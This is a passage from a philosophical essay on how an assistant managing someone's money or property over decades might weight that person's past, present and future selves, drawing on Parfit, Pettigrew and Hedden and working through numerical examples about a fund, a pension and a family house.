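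If Steuwer is right about continuity, Maria has no basis for discounting her own future, and an assistant has no discount to copy. He also gives a reason to doubt that Maria at 70 is just another person to Maria at 50. At 70 she can remember experiences she had at 50 from the inside and carry out intentions she formed then, and outside science fiction these links do not hold between different people. Both points favour a trustee that treats Maria's life as a whole.

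His case is strongest for suffering. A person may dread being tortured after the onset of dementia as much as before it, without thinking that their wishes after onset should count as much as their wishes now. His paper also focuses on one moral question, whether the separateness of persons is an objection to utilitarianism, which adds up benefits and burdens across people. He names paternalism as one of the views Parfit wanted to revise but does not pursue it. Parfit's appeal to beneficence would hold either way, because Maria's suffering at 70 is bad whether or not she resembles a separate person.

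The philosopher David Brink defends equal concern on different grounds. As Steuwer reports, Brink argues that the agent who deliberates and acts is the person and not the stage, since otherwise a single life would contain many overlapping agents, such as Maria at 50 and Maria from 48 to 52. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, describes how Brink extends temporal neutrality, the requirement of equal concern for all one's selves, to conflicts between earlier and later values. Brink holds that people usually start such changes in their values voluntarily, and that this control keeps the later self connected to the earlier one. When the values conflict, he thinks the person should act on whichever set is in fact better, even if she does not hold it yet.

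Viganò objects that people cannot do this, because they know too little about what they will come to value. An assistant would have the same difficulty, and it would also have to judge whether going home to the valley is a worthier aim than running a bakery. It can care equally about how well Maria fares at each age without making that judgement. It has to make it only when deciding whose values should determine how the money is used.

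### Welfare and authority

The connectedness weight therefore determines both how much a stage's welfare counts and how much authority that stage has to tell the assistant what to do. A single weight may not be right for both.

Shoemaker (2007), in *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns*, argued that the concerns people associate with identity differ in kind and may relate to identity in very different ways. Shoemaker (2016), in *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism*, examines several of these concerns and finds a different relation behind each. Special concern for one's own future comes closest to what Parfit had in mind, since it depends on lasting values, memories, intentions and goals. Looking forward to an experience, or dreading it, seems to need only a properly connected stream of awareness, which even a person who cared about nothing could have.

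Responsibility depends on whether the values and intentions that produced an action have survived. After a blow to the head, a person could lose most of their psychology and still be responsible for an earlier act if the few concerns behind it remained. Compensation can depend on the body instead. Shoemaker imagines breaking the wrist of a man, Johann, who then enters a fugue state and becomes someone psychologically quite different, called Sebastian. Healing Sebastian's wrist still seems to compensate for the injury, although hardly any of Johann's psychology is left.

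Shoemaker does not include authority to give instructions in his list of concerns, but one of his examples suggests how to extend the approach to it. In it, a woman whose personality changes completely after a brain injury still owns her car and is still married to her husband. Likewise, Maria at 50 would not lose the fund if she forgot her whole life before 40. She has authority over it because the money is hers, she is competent to decide, and she is the one who can be asked. None of these reasons depends on how closely she is connected to any other stage of her life.

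Maria's welfare and her authority therefore carry different weight at both 70 and 30. At 70 she will be able to suffer from poverty as much as anyone, so her welfare can count in full, but her 70-year-old self cannot yet instruct anybody. At 30 she gave an instruction that may still have some force, but nothing can now make her better or worse off at that age. If authority resembles responsibility, the force of that instruction depends much more on whether the values behind it survive than on the total number of psychological links. How much Maria remembers of her twenties does not settle whether she still loves the valley.

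In the trustee's sum, the pension scores 15 and the bakery 11. If Maria at 50 asks for the bakery, an assistant with a single set of weights must either overrule her or reduce the weight on her old age until the bakery scores higher. An assistant that separates welfare from authority can tell her plainly how much worse off the bakery would leave her at 70, without discounting that loss, and then accept her decision.

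The person's authority might still have limits, and Viganò offers one way to set them. She argues that people have a duty to preserve their future selves' ability to live by whatever values they turn out to have, which means protecting what any set of values requires, such as health, adequate education, income and basic rights. A young athlete may devote herself to sport, for example, but should also get an education that would let her change course. For Viganò, a choice either protects these conditions or fails to, and the duty does not weaken where psychological connections are weaker.

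By this standard, Maria may spend the fund on the bakery if she will still have enough to live on at 70. Viganò gives only examples of the necessary conditions, so the standard does not specify how much is enough. Her theory also concerns what people owe themselves, so an assistant that refused to release the money would be enforcing a duty Maria owes to herself. As with copying her discount, something about the assistant's role would have to entitle it to do this.

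## Turning connectedness into weights on a person's stages

The weights in the examples so far, such as 0.4 for Maria at 70, were invented. Anyone who builds a graded target has to explain where the weights come from and why a weighted sum is the right way to combine what the person wants at each stage. Pettigrew (2018) treats both questions in the most detail, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He asks which values a person should use to make a choice that may change those values, such as whether to adopt a child. Like Parfit, he writes about people deciding for themselves.

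### The Aggregate Utility Solution

Pettigrew treats a person as a group made up of their past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on the group's behalf. He calls his method the Aggregate Utility Solution. It has four steps:

1. The present self lists the ways its life might go. It gives each one a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, on the supposition that it takes a particular option.
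2. For each possible life, it writes down a utility function for every stage. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that measures how strongly the stage wants it.
3. It takes a weighted average of the stages' utilities, using weights that add up to 1 within each possible life.
4. It multiplies each average by the credence in that life, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total.

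In symbols, where *k* runs over possible lives and *t* over the stages in each:

V(a) = Σₖ P(k | a) · Σₜ αₖₜ · uₖₜ(a)

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values police work at 3 and conservation work at 5. Police training would make her more conformist, and she would then value police work at 10. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation work scores 5. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7.

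The method averages utilities across the person's selves but uses only the present self's credences. All the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can object if the present self relies on its own best estimate, which already takes into account what it knows about the others' beliefs. The other selves could object if the present self used only its own values, because they do not share those values.

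### Why he averages utilities

Pettigrew could instead have combined the stages' rankings of the options, as an election combines ballots. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet three modest conditions at once: if every member prefers one option to another, the group must too; no single member's ranking may always become the group's; and the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how the members rank those two. Pettigrew gives up the third condition for rankings, because where a member ranks other options gives some indication of how strongly they prefer one of the two to the other.

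Utilities measure the strength of a preference directly. Pettigrew imagines three voters who value option A at 10, 4 and 7 and option B at 1, 5 and 3. Three other voters value A at 5, 1 and 6 and B at 4, 10 and 4. In both groups the first and third voters prefer A and the second prefers B, so a method that uses only rankings must treat the groups alike. But A has the higher average utility in the first group, 7 to 3, while B has the higher average in the second, 6 to 4.

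He argues for averaging from a principle he calls minimal mutilation, which requires the combined utilities to be no further than necessary from those of the individuals. We can treat each stage as a point whose coordinates are its utilities for the various outcomes. If we measure straight-line distance between points, weighted averages are the only combinations for which no alternative is closer to every stage at once.

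Pettigrew derives straight-line distance from five conditions. The first four also allow a measure that adds up the gaps between utilities. On that measure, a combination could take its utility for the land from Maria at 30 and its utility for the bakery from Maria at 50, and no alternative would be closer to both. The fifth condition excludes this measure by requiring two sets of utilities to be further apart when they put outcomes in a different order. A reader who doubts the fifth condition has less reason to average. Even together, the five conditions do not constrain the weights, since giving all the weight to the present stage still produces a weighted average.

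The result can also depend on how finely the person describes the outcomes, a problem Pettigrew takes from Matthias Hild. Suppose Pettigrew is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. At every point in his life, he would assign a value of 2 to being her parent and 1 to not being her parent. But his later selves will come to like whichever temperament they think she has and dislike the other. If he describes the outcomes more finely, as Sophie being an introvert or an extrovert, and weights his selves equally, adopting her scores 0 and not adopting her still scores 1. Pettigrew proposes using a description detailed enough to include everything that any of the selves cares about. That makes the method consistent, but in this case it advises against an adoption that all his selves favour. An assistant that followed it might have to act against a preference shared by all of Maria's stages.

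### Putting different selves on one scale

Pettigrew's average, like any weighted sum, needs a common scale. The standard way to measure utility is by the risks a person would take to get an outcome, but this does not fix the zero or the unit of each person's scale.

Pettigrew considers several ways to fix them. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in each person's position and comparing outcomes from there. Doing so is hardest when a choice would change someone deeply, which is when the comparison matters most. Another rule sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. Under this rule, a man could raise the utility of his lemon ice cream by imagining worse tortures, because adding a worse outcome at the bottom moves the others up the scale. A third approach looks for outcomes that both selves value equally. Pettigrew thinks there may be none, because a fully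 described outcome includes Aneri's career, and police training changes how much she values any outcome that includes that career.

Pettigrew settles on matching intervals. Aneri, for example, may be able to judge that she likes life as a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream more than she used to, and that the increase is as large as her earlier preference for chocolate over vanilla. Two suitable judgements of this kind fix both the zero and the unit. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to ask this of people, because they only have to compare differences, not sense the absolute strength of a desire. The comparison is easier for a later self, who remembers the earlier one, than for an earlier self, who has to predict how the later one will feel. Maria at 50 has the harder task when the question is about her old age, because she is then the earlier self.

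### Fernando's pension

Another of Pettigrew's examples resembles Maria's problem. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to effective charities after he retires, and he cannot reverse the decision to accept. He wants to sign up now, but expects that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

The following ages and scores are illustrative and not Pettigrew's. Fernando is 40, and declining the offer scores 0 at every age. Signing up scores +8 at 40, 0 at 55 and −10 at 70. His values will change in the same way whatever he decides, so his selves' scales only need to share a unit. Aneri's choice affects which values she will have, so her selves' scales also need a common zero.

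| Weights at 40, 55 and 70 | Sum | Total | Sign up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (present stage only) | 8 | +8 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 (equal) | 8 + 0 − 10 | −2 | No |
| 1, 0.7, 0.4 (graded) | 8 + 0 − 4 | +4 | Yes |

The graded answer changes from yes to no when the weight on Fernando at 70 passes 0.8. The weight on him at 55 makes no difference, because he is indifferent at that age.

Following Parfit, Pettigrew recommends weighting each self by how closely it is connected to the present one. He denies that rationality requires equal weights. He argues that a person who gave distant selves equal weight would feel alienated from the resulting decisions, because they would reflect concerns the person hardly recognises. He counts shared memories, beliefs and values as connections, and he also gives some weight to past selves whose sacrifices benefit the present one. Because the weights are measured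 from the present self, they change as the person ages. This can expose the person to trades that leave them worse off, though Pettigrew denies that it makes them irrational.

### Whether the method gives any advice

Pettigrew wants his theory to help people make hard choices, but Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that its help is limited. The theory requires weights that add up to 1 but does not specify their values, so Fernando cannot use its strictly rational part to decide whether to sign up. He can use it to check that a decision he has reached by other means fits some set of weights, which Burri calls a quality-assurance role.

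Pettigrew accepts that rationality leaves the weights largely open. The second half of his book offers considerations for setting them, and Burri quotes him as saying that some weights are more reasonable than others. Pettigrew goes a little further in a 2021 blog post for Open for Debate, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, where he argues that people owe their future selves some weight because present decisions affect those selves. He thinks the present self may count for a bit more, and that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room". If he is right, counting only the present stage is morally wrong, but Fernando could still choose a weight above or below 0.8.

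Burri doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better. A person can accept that freedom because they can think through the considerations and decide. An assistant needs numerical weights, and by choosing them it makes part of Fernando's decision for him.

### Weighting stages by how close their values are

In his fourteenth chapter, Pettigrew gives a separate argument for including shared values in the measure. Under equal weighting, a person can sometimes do better by changing their values than by changing the world. Suppose someone values their oppressive society at 2 and a less oppressive one at 6. They could campaign for the better society or train themselves to value the present one at 15. With equal weights on their past, present and future selves, campaigning scores an average of 6 and adapting scores 6.3. Pettigrew finds it intolerable that someone should come to value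 oppression instead of reducing it, and he thinks that even in milder cases people who adapt so readily have sold out.

He therefore proposes giving a self more weight the closer its values are to the present self's, other things being equal. Only values that bear on the outcomes the present self thinks possible should count. If Fernando's taste in music changes by the time he is 70, that should not affect how much weight his 70-year-old self gets in decisions about the pension.

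Pettigrew sees an advantage in this proposal: Fernando at 70 cannot decide the outcome just by caring intensely. If only memories and beliefs determined the weights, a strong enough objection would outweigh everything else. The proposal also counts similarity of values, so his weight falls as his objection grows, and Pettigrew says the two effects balance so that Fernando signs up.

That depends on how fast the weight falls. The table shows the total for signing up under two rules, when Fernando's score at 70 is −10, −20 or −40. One rule fixes his weight at 0.4. The other halves it for every 10 points of difference between his scores at 40 and 70.

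| Weight on Fernando at 70 | Score −10 | Score −20 | Score −40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.4 | +4 | 0 | −8 |
| Halved for every 10 points of difference | +5.1 | +5.1 | +6.6 |

Under the halving rule, Fernando at 70 can object four times as strongly yet reduce the total by only half as much. A gentler rule, such as a weight of 10 / (10 + difference), would let his objection win only once his score fell below −72.

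Any graded target that counts shared values has a structural problem, because a stage loses weight when it disagrees with the present one. When the stages agree about an option, almost any weights give the same answer, so the weights matter mainly when the stages disagree. The target therefore moves towards counting only the present stage in the decisions that need a compromise between stages. Pettigrew objected to making the present self a dictator because a person could then never break free of their current values unless doing so served those values. A steep enough penalty for disagreement has much the same effect.

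Fernando's example makes this look attractive because his present values are more generous. In the published book, as Burri quotes it, the older Fernando wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets, which makes him even harder to sympathise with. Burri reverses the case with Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and knows that she will prefer charity when she retires. On Pettigrew's proposal, she should bind herself to pay for the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give the later Fernanda more weight because her values are morally better. Pettigrew's framework can accommodate that, but an assistant would then have to judge which of its principal's values were better, as it would on Brink's view.

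Weighting by nearness also penalizes changes that a person hopes for. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness over frivolity, yet wishes he were a little more like his light-hearted friend Gail. If he succeeds, his later self will get less weight than if he had stayed the same. Philosophers call values about one's own values higher-order. Pettigrew rejects a method based on them because it would let them veto all the others. Strohmaier (2021), in a review also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that they deserve more than the three pages Pettigrew gives them, especially as they reappear in chapter 14. Giang's case supports that complaint. A measure could give higher-order values some influence without a veto, for instance by reducing the penalty for changes the person wants.

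### Leaving values out of the measure

The obvious fix is to leave values out of the measure of connectedness. Fernando at 70 would then keep his weight of 0.4 however much he disagreed, and he would defeat the plan once his score fell below −20. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for him to defeat it this way. That is persuasive if Fernando merely wants portraits very badly, but if he needs the money for medical care, a stronger objection reflects a greater need and should count for more.

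Values are hard to remove from the measure, however. Fernando's intention to give to charity links the two stages only if he carries it out, and he would abandon it because his values had changed. Generosity is both a value and a character trait. To keep disagreement out of the measure, an assistant would also have to ignore many intentions and traits, which leaves mostly memories and factual beliefs. Those are a poor basis for the weights, because forgetting most of his forties would not obviously give Fernando less claim to his pension, and Shoemaker thought lasting values and goals were among the links most important to a person's concern for their future.

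A narrower repair leaves out only the values in dispute. If Fernando at 70 still loves his children and cares about honest dealing, those links to his younger self can count, while his views on charity do not. Pettigrew's refinement does the opposite, counting only the values that bear on the decision. The narrower repair stops a stage from losing weight merely because it disagrees about the matter at hand, and it keeps more of what Parfit meant by connectedness. But the weights would vary from one decision to the next, and someone would have to decide which values were in dispute. If Fernando's new attitude to charity is part of a religious conversion, most of his values may be in dispute, leaving few to measure connectedness by.

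### Raw and normalised weights

The graded weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.4 add up to 2.1, but Pettigrew requires weights that add up to 1. Dividing each weight by 2.1 normalises them to about 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19, and the total for signing up falls from 4 to 1.9. The answer is still yes, because declining scores 0 either way. Normalising never changes the ranking of options when every option has the same stages with the same weights.

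Weighting a person's stages by connectedness can change the ranking of options when an option affects how connected the later stages are. Steuwer gives the example of a young woman deciding whether to go to university. Suppose her present self values both options at 5. If she stays at home, her later self has a weight of 0.8 and values that life at 6. If she goes, her later self has a weight of 0.4 but values that life at 9.

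| Option | Raw total | Normalised total |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 9.8 | 9.8 ÷ 1.8 = 5.4 |
| Go to university | 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.6 | 8.6 ÷ 1.4 = 6.1 |

With raw weights, staying at home scores higher, although her present self is indifferent and her later self would be more satisfied with university. University scores lower because it changes her, which reduces the total weight on the stages of her life. The raw result also depends on where the scale has its zero. If every score were 10 points lower, the raw totals would be −8.2 for staying and −5.4 for going, so university would win even though her preferences were the same. The normalised totals favour university by the same margin in both cases.

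If an assistant's utility scale has an arbitrary zero, the assistant should normalise its weights so that they sum to one. The drawback appears when the options differ in how long the person lives, because an extra year that is good but below average lowers the weighted average. Raw weights would count that year as a gain, but only if zero on the scale marks the point at which a year is worth having.

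Neither kind of weight determines how many stages to count. Suppose Fernando lives to 85, his score stays at −10 after he turns 70, and his weight keeps falling steadily to 0.1. With four stages, at 40, 55, 70 and 85, the raw total for signing up is +3. With one stage for each year, and scores and weights that change evenly between those ages, it is about −17. His present self is one of four stages in the first calculation and one of forty-six in the second. Normalising brings both totals closer to zero, but he still signs up in the first case and declines in the second.

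## Which stage the connectedness is measured from

Fernando's weights are all measured from Fernando at 40, because he is the one deciding. Connectedness holds between two stages, so an instruction to weight each stage by its connectedness is incomplete until it names the reference stage, the one the others are measured from. Parfit didn't need to specify one because he was asking how much a person may care about their own future, and that person is always at a particular point in their life. An assistant that serves one person for thirty years has no such point of its own, so it needs someone to tell it which stage to measure from.

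Suppose Ines inherits her family's house at 30, sets up an assistant to manage her property, and tells it never to sell. At 45 the upkeep has begun to annoy her, and a buyer makes an offer. If she turns it down, most of the burden will fall on her at 60, when the roof will need replacing and she will want a flat near her friends. Keeping the house is worth +10 by the standards of Ines at 30, −4 at 45 and −7 at 60, and selling scores 0 at every age. Connectedness is 0.6 between 30 and 45, 0.6 between 45 and 60, and 0.2 between 30 and 60. Each stage's connectedness with itself is 1.

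| Reference stage | Sum for keeping the house | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines at 30 | 10 + 0.6 × (−4) + 0.2 × (−7) | +6.2 | Keep |
| Ines at 45 | 0.6 × 10 − 4 + 0.6 × (−7) | −2.2 | Sell |
| Ines at 60 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × (−4) − 7 | −7.4 | Sell |

All three rows use the same scores and connectedness figures, so better measurement would not make them agree. Bricker, in *Prudence*, met a similar difficulty when he tried to judge whether someone had led a prudent life by that person's own concept of the good. That concept changes during a life, and earlier and later versions may conflict radically.

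### The stage that set up the assistant

Ines at 30 gave the assistant its instructions, and an assistant that measures connectedness from her has a fixed target. Machine-learning researchers draw a similar contrast between objectives that use a person's initial preferences and objectives that use their preferences at each moment. In *Later Selves and Moral Principles*, Parfit describes a commitment that seems to work this way. A young Russian socialist arranges to give away the land he will inherit and makes his wife promise never to let him undo the arrangement. In middle age he asks her to undo it. Parfit thinks she might well consider herself still bound, because she made the promise to the young man and her husband can no longer release her on the young man's behalf.

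Much depends on what the assistant promised, however. Parfit points out that someone can promise "I shall help you, and all your later selves", and that a change in the person who received such a promise would not plausibly undermine it. If the assistant's terms of service include a promise like this, Ines at 30 has no special claim just because she was the one who agreed to them.

The date of the agreement is also arbitrary. If Ines had waited until she was 45 to set up an assistant, the total would have been −2.2, even though her life, values and house would be the same. Once she reaches 60, an assistant that still measures connectedness from age 30 gives her opinion of her own home a weight of 0.2.

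The assistant's long obedience does not bring the two stages closer either. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), part of a philosophy dissertation that fills in Parfit's account of psychological links, gives the example of Sarah, who intends to read the complete works of Aristotle but gives up after a few months. A fanatical admirer of Aristotle hears of this, imprisons her, and threatens to kill her unless she reads them. Her old intention helped to cause the reading, but she reads because she wants to stay alive, so the intention does not link her to her earlier self. Likewise, if Ines has dropped her plan to keep the house, thirty years of repairs ordered by the assistant are not evidence that the plan has lasted.

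### The present stage

Ines at 45 has the same claim to decide about the house as Maria at 50 has to decide about her fund. In his blog post, Pettigrew adds that the present self, which decides for the whole group, will later step down and hand that power to a successor. This fits Parfit's suggestion that people can use "I" to cover only the part of their life to which they are most strongly connected at the time they speak. When Ines says "I" at 45, the word could cover much of her late thirties and early fifties but little beyond them.

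The reference stage moves as she ages, so the assistant keeps the house when she is 30 and sells it when she is 45, no matter how much it has spent on restoration in between. The shifting weights can also lead it into a series of trades that leaves her worse off.

The present stage also has to last longer than a mood. Pettigrew thinks that a person who takes one more chocolate and regrets it still values health over pleasure, but an urge interferes with the usual path from values to action. He thinks the economists' view, that the person briefly switched to valuing pleasure more, misses the inner conflict people feel when tempted. If he is right, an assistant that measures from the present stage should look for Ines's settled values at 45, which her latest message may not express.

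### Hedden's time-slice view

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the MIT philosopher Brian Hedden argues that rationality concerns the person at a moment. He defends two claims. The first, Synchronicity, is that the attitudes you ought to have at a time do not depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times. The past can still matter indirectly, for instance through what you remember. The second, Impartiality, is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines the view as ruling out any basic requirement that a person could violate over time without violating a requirement that applies at a single time.

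Hedden's first argument uses a fission case in which a teletransporter replaces a woman with two duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. If the Los Angeles duplicate learns something new, we can work out what she should now believe from her present evidence, without settling whether she is the original woman. Hedden concludes that the requirements of rationality should not mention identity over time. His second argument is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state.

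A physicist who changes his preferred interpretation of quantum mechanics several times in one day, without any new evidence, looks like a counterexample. He seems irrational, whereas a group of physicists who hold the same range of views does not. Hedden answers that the physicists in the group may reasonably disagree because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, as the single physicist does throughout the day, they too would have to agree.

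That paper concerns belief, but Hedden's 2015 book, *Reasons without Persons*, extends the view to preferences and actions. Lenman (2017) writes in *Reasons without Humans* that the book rejects both the principle that a person's most basic preferences should stay the same over time and the principle that people should defer to the preferences of their future selves. Hedden still held the view in 2026, when Dizikes reported in *Using Reason, Again and Again* that Hedden thinks of a person's past selves as something like teammates. On this view, the instruction Ines gave at 30 and the wishes she will have at 60 bind her at 45 only through what she remembers, expects and cares about at that age.

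Hedden therefore gives Ines at 45 a reason to decide from her standpoint at that age, but no reason to weight her other stages by connectedness. If her connectedness to Ines at 30 were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the graded total measured from 45 would be 9 − 4 − 4.2, or +0.8, and the assistant would keep the house, even though keeping it would still score −4 by her own standards at 45.

Hedden considers replacing identity with Parfit's Relation R in rules about belief, and finds two problems. He doubts that anyone could write a precise rule in which a past stage constrains present beliefs in proportion to how connected it is to the present stage, and a cut-off point would be arbitrary. He also asks why this connection should affect what a person ought to believe, since it is not evidence about anything they are trying to find out. The first problem is less serious for preferences, because Pettigrew's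 weighted average is a precise rule of that kind. Parfit's comparison with friendship partly answers the second, since people do care more when a relation is closer. But that answer covers only how much Ines may care at 45, and she might not care in proportion to her links.

Hedden's critics point out that someone can be rational at every moment and still accomplish nothing. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a student, Capricious Carrie, who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist, and never finishes a degree. The reviewer argues that each day's choice fits her wish for a degree, so Hedden cannot call her irrational at any particular time. Lenman describes a Russian nobleman who gives generously to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative causes in his old age, so the gifts cancel out.

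Hedden replies that rational requirements do not apply to sequences of actions, and that stable intentions are like a good memory, which is desirable but which a person can lack without being irrational. The reviewer has some sympathy with this and suggests that Carrie may lack decisiveness rather than rationality. This answer protects Hedden's theory but makes it less useful as a guide for an assistant. People want help with a bad memory, and they may want help with unstable plans too. An assistant could accept that Carrie is rational on Tuesday and still remind her what she enrolled in on Monday.

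Lenman's deeper objection is that reasoning about what to do aims at things that do not exist at a single moment. Aristotle thought it aimed at flourishing, which is a settled state. Tenenbaum (2023) bases his theory of rationality on the efficient pursuit of a conception of the good life, and denies that momentary mental states have the primary role. Ferrero (2014), in *Diachronic Structural Rationality*, takes a middle position. He finds that rationality puts only limited pressure on people to keep the same attitudes over time, and that the most important pressure is only against arbitrary interference with how they retain them. On this view, Ines could change her mind about the house without fault, but it would matter if an assistant arbitrarily disrupted her commitment to it.

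Even on a strict time-slice view, the earlier stage has some power. DiGiovanni's *Against Dynamic Consistency* treats an earlier self as another agent with whom the later one may need to coordinate, and allows the earlier self to make commitments that influence the later one. At 30, Ines could have put the house into a trust. Her present self would then face a legal obstacle, but the trust would not give her a rational duty to agree with her younger self.

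### The stage that will live with the result

Another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and receive a free trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the rides now but probably won't at ninety. It seems foolish to judge the trip by his present tastes when he won't have them by the time he goes. By the same reasoning, if Ines will bear most of the cost of the house at 60, the assistant should measure connectedness from that age, which gives a total of −7.4.

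Few decisions affect a person at only one age. Ines will also live in the house at 46 and at 59. If an assistant measures connectedness from the stage at which she would pay the most, it might switch to a different stage because a builder revised his estimate.

A choice can also determine which later stage will evaluate it. Pettigrew imagines that Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months removes the risk. She now much prefers to wait. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably come to love that particular child so much that she would not exchange them for any other. Measured from that later stage, conceiving now looks like the better choice. Cheragh has the opposite problem, because she would regret either choice. Writing the novel she has planned would raise her literary standards, and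 she would then wish she had not written it, but if she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had.

In these cases, a rule that leaves the decision to the later stage does not identify anyone until the decision has been made. Ines might be in the same position if another fifteen years in the house would make her love it. Pettigrew rejects relying on later values alone because doing so gives too little weight to what the person values now.

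### An idealised stage

The assistant could instead measure from Ines as she would be if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought calmly about them. This would remove mistakes and passing temptations. But direct links are causal and hold only between real stages, so the assistant could only estimate how similar this hypothetical Ines is to the actual one, and no record of her life could show whether the estimate was right. If it estimated the hypothetical Ines's connectedness with the stages at 30, 45 and 60 as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the total would be +3.5. With 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, it would be −3.1.

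If Ines's values have genuinely changed, information alone will not reconcile her stages, and the assistant must again decide which of them to idealise. It could avoid this choice if full rationality would bring the stages to the same view, and Hedden believes something like this. He holds that, for a given body of evidence, only one set of basic preferences is rational. If so, every idealised stage with the same evidence would give the same answer, and the assistant would not need to weight the stages. Lenman finds Hedden's argument for this far too quick, and objects that such ideals have little bearing on actual people. He also notes that people may value reasoning for themselves so much that they would refuse to hand it over to an outside agency, however reliable.

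*The Diachronic Self* argues that people may mind a loss of connectedness less when the change brings them closer to their "ideal selves". The ideal then only adjusts the weight on a later stage, and connectedness still has to be measured from a real stage.

### Every stage as a reference stage

An assistant could avoid choosing a stage by measuring from each one and adding the results. For the house, the sum is 6.2 − 2.2 − 7.4 = −3.4, so the assistant sells it. This is equivalent to weighting each stage by its total connectedness with all the stages, including itself. Ines at 30 gets a weight of 1 + 0.6 + 0.2, or 1.8. At 45 she gets 2.2, and at 60 she gets 1.8 again. Growing older does not by itself change these weights.

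Ines at 45 gets the most weight because she is fifteen years from both other stages, whereas each of those is fifteen years from one stage and thirty from the other. Middle age gets the most weight in any life where links fade steadily with time, whatever the person cares about at that age. Suppose a plan is worth +6 to Ines at 30, −11 at 45 and +6 at 60. With equal weights, the plan scores +1 and is accepted. Weighted by total connectedness, it scores 10.8 − 24.2 + 10.8, or −2.6, and is rejected. Over a whole life, this method gives the least weight to childhood and extreme old age, when people depend most on others to protect them.

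Leaving out each stage's link with itself makes the bias worse, since the weights become 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8. Dividing the life into more stages also makes it worse, even with those links included. With three stages, the middle one has 22% more weight than the ends. With one stage for every year from 30 to 60, and connectedness falling evenly between the figures already given, the middle year has 32% more.

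Adding stages at either end of Ines's life can reverse the decision even if she has no opinion about the house at those stages. The next table adds Ines at 15 and then at 75, and at both ages she scores keeping the house at 0. As before, connectedness depends only on the number of years between two stages, and it is zero at 45 years or more.

| Stages counted | Weights | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
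| 30, 45, 60 | 1.8, 2.2, 1.8 | −3.4 | Sell |
| 15, 30, 45, 60 | 1.8, 2.4, 2.4, 1.8 | +1.8 | Keep |
| 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 | 1.8, 2.4, 2.6, 2.4, 1.8 | −3.2 | Sell |

Counting Ines's adolescence strengthens her vote at 30 for the house, because it adds a neighbouring stage before that age. Expecting her to live to 75 likewise strengthens her vote at 60 by adding a stage after it. A doctor's opinion about how long she will live could therefore decide whether the assistant sells the house, even though she will have no view about it in the extra years.

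### Whether connectedness can choose for itself

Someone who wants to rely on connectedness alone could use it to pick the reference stage. The simplest method is to choose the stage with the highest total, which is Ines at 45. A more elaborate method is to weight each stage as a reference by its total (1.8, 2.2 and 1.8), recalculate the totals, and repeat until their proportions stop changing. The proportions settle at about 1 to 1.26 to 1, and keeping the house then scores about −2.0. Neither method requires anyone to name a stage, but both assume that a stage with more links should have more say. Someone who thinks older people should have more say because they have learned more could reject that assumption while accepting every connectedness figure in the example.

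Parfit says that his view of identity makes certain moral claims more plausible but does not entail them. So each candidate needs a further moral argument. Measuring from 30 treats the original agreement as binding, and measuring from 45 treats Ines as entitled to run her own affairs. The case for 60 is that people should have a say in what will happen to them. An idealised stage gets its authority from better reasoning, and adding up all the stages assumes that each has an equal right to judge.

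Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, suggests a way to avoid judging all of a person's stages by the standards of one. He argues that a person acts as a single agent over time only when their separate temporal selves share a practical standpoint, which continuity alone cannot produce. When Ines's stages share a standpoint, the assistant can act on it without choosing a reference stage, but her stages do not share one about the house.

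The present stage has the strongest claim but, as with Maria's fund, that claim does not depend on connectedness. It also entitles Ines to sell the house whatever the weights are, so the weights matter only if she wants the assistant to use them. She could then choose the reference stage herself. If she chooses her 30-year-old self when she is 45, and her 60-year-old self when she is 60, the assistant has to determine which instruction has authority before it can measure connectedness.

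## Shifting weights and trades that leave the person worse off

An assistant that measures connectedness from the person's present stage has to recalculate its weights as that stage changes. In 2018 the philosopher Arif Ahmed argued that weights like these can lead a person to make a series of trades that leaves them worse off at some time and never better off. Pettigrew devotes a chapter of his book to answering him.

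Ahmed criticizes Parfit's case for discounting by connectedness. He sets aside the ordinary reasons for wanting good things early, such as interest on savings and the risk of dying first, and considers only well-being that is certain to arrive and will be just as good when it does.

### Why the links fade ever more slowly

In Ahmed's model, each link has a fixed chance of breaking in any short period, however long it has lasted. That chance is high for a memory of yesterday's lunch and low for a character trait. The short-lived links tend to break first, so the ones that remain are mostly durable, and the share of remaining links that breaks in each period gets smaller. Ahmed compares this to a mixture of polonium-212, which decays very quickly, and uranium-235, which decays very slowly. Once most of the polonium has decayed, the mixture decays at nearly the uranium's rate.

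Ahmed's imaginary agent, Alice, loses half of her memory links and a fifth of her trait links each day. He admits that these rates are unrealistically fast. If both kinds have equal weight, her connectedness to herself T days from now is:

w(T) = 0.5 × 0.5ᵀ + 0.5 × 0.8ᵀ

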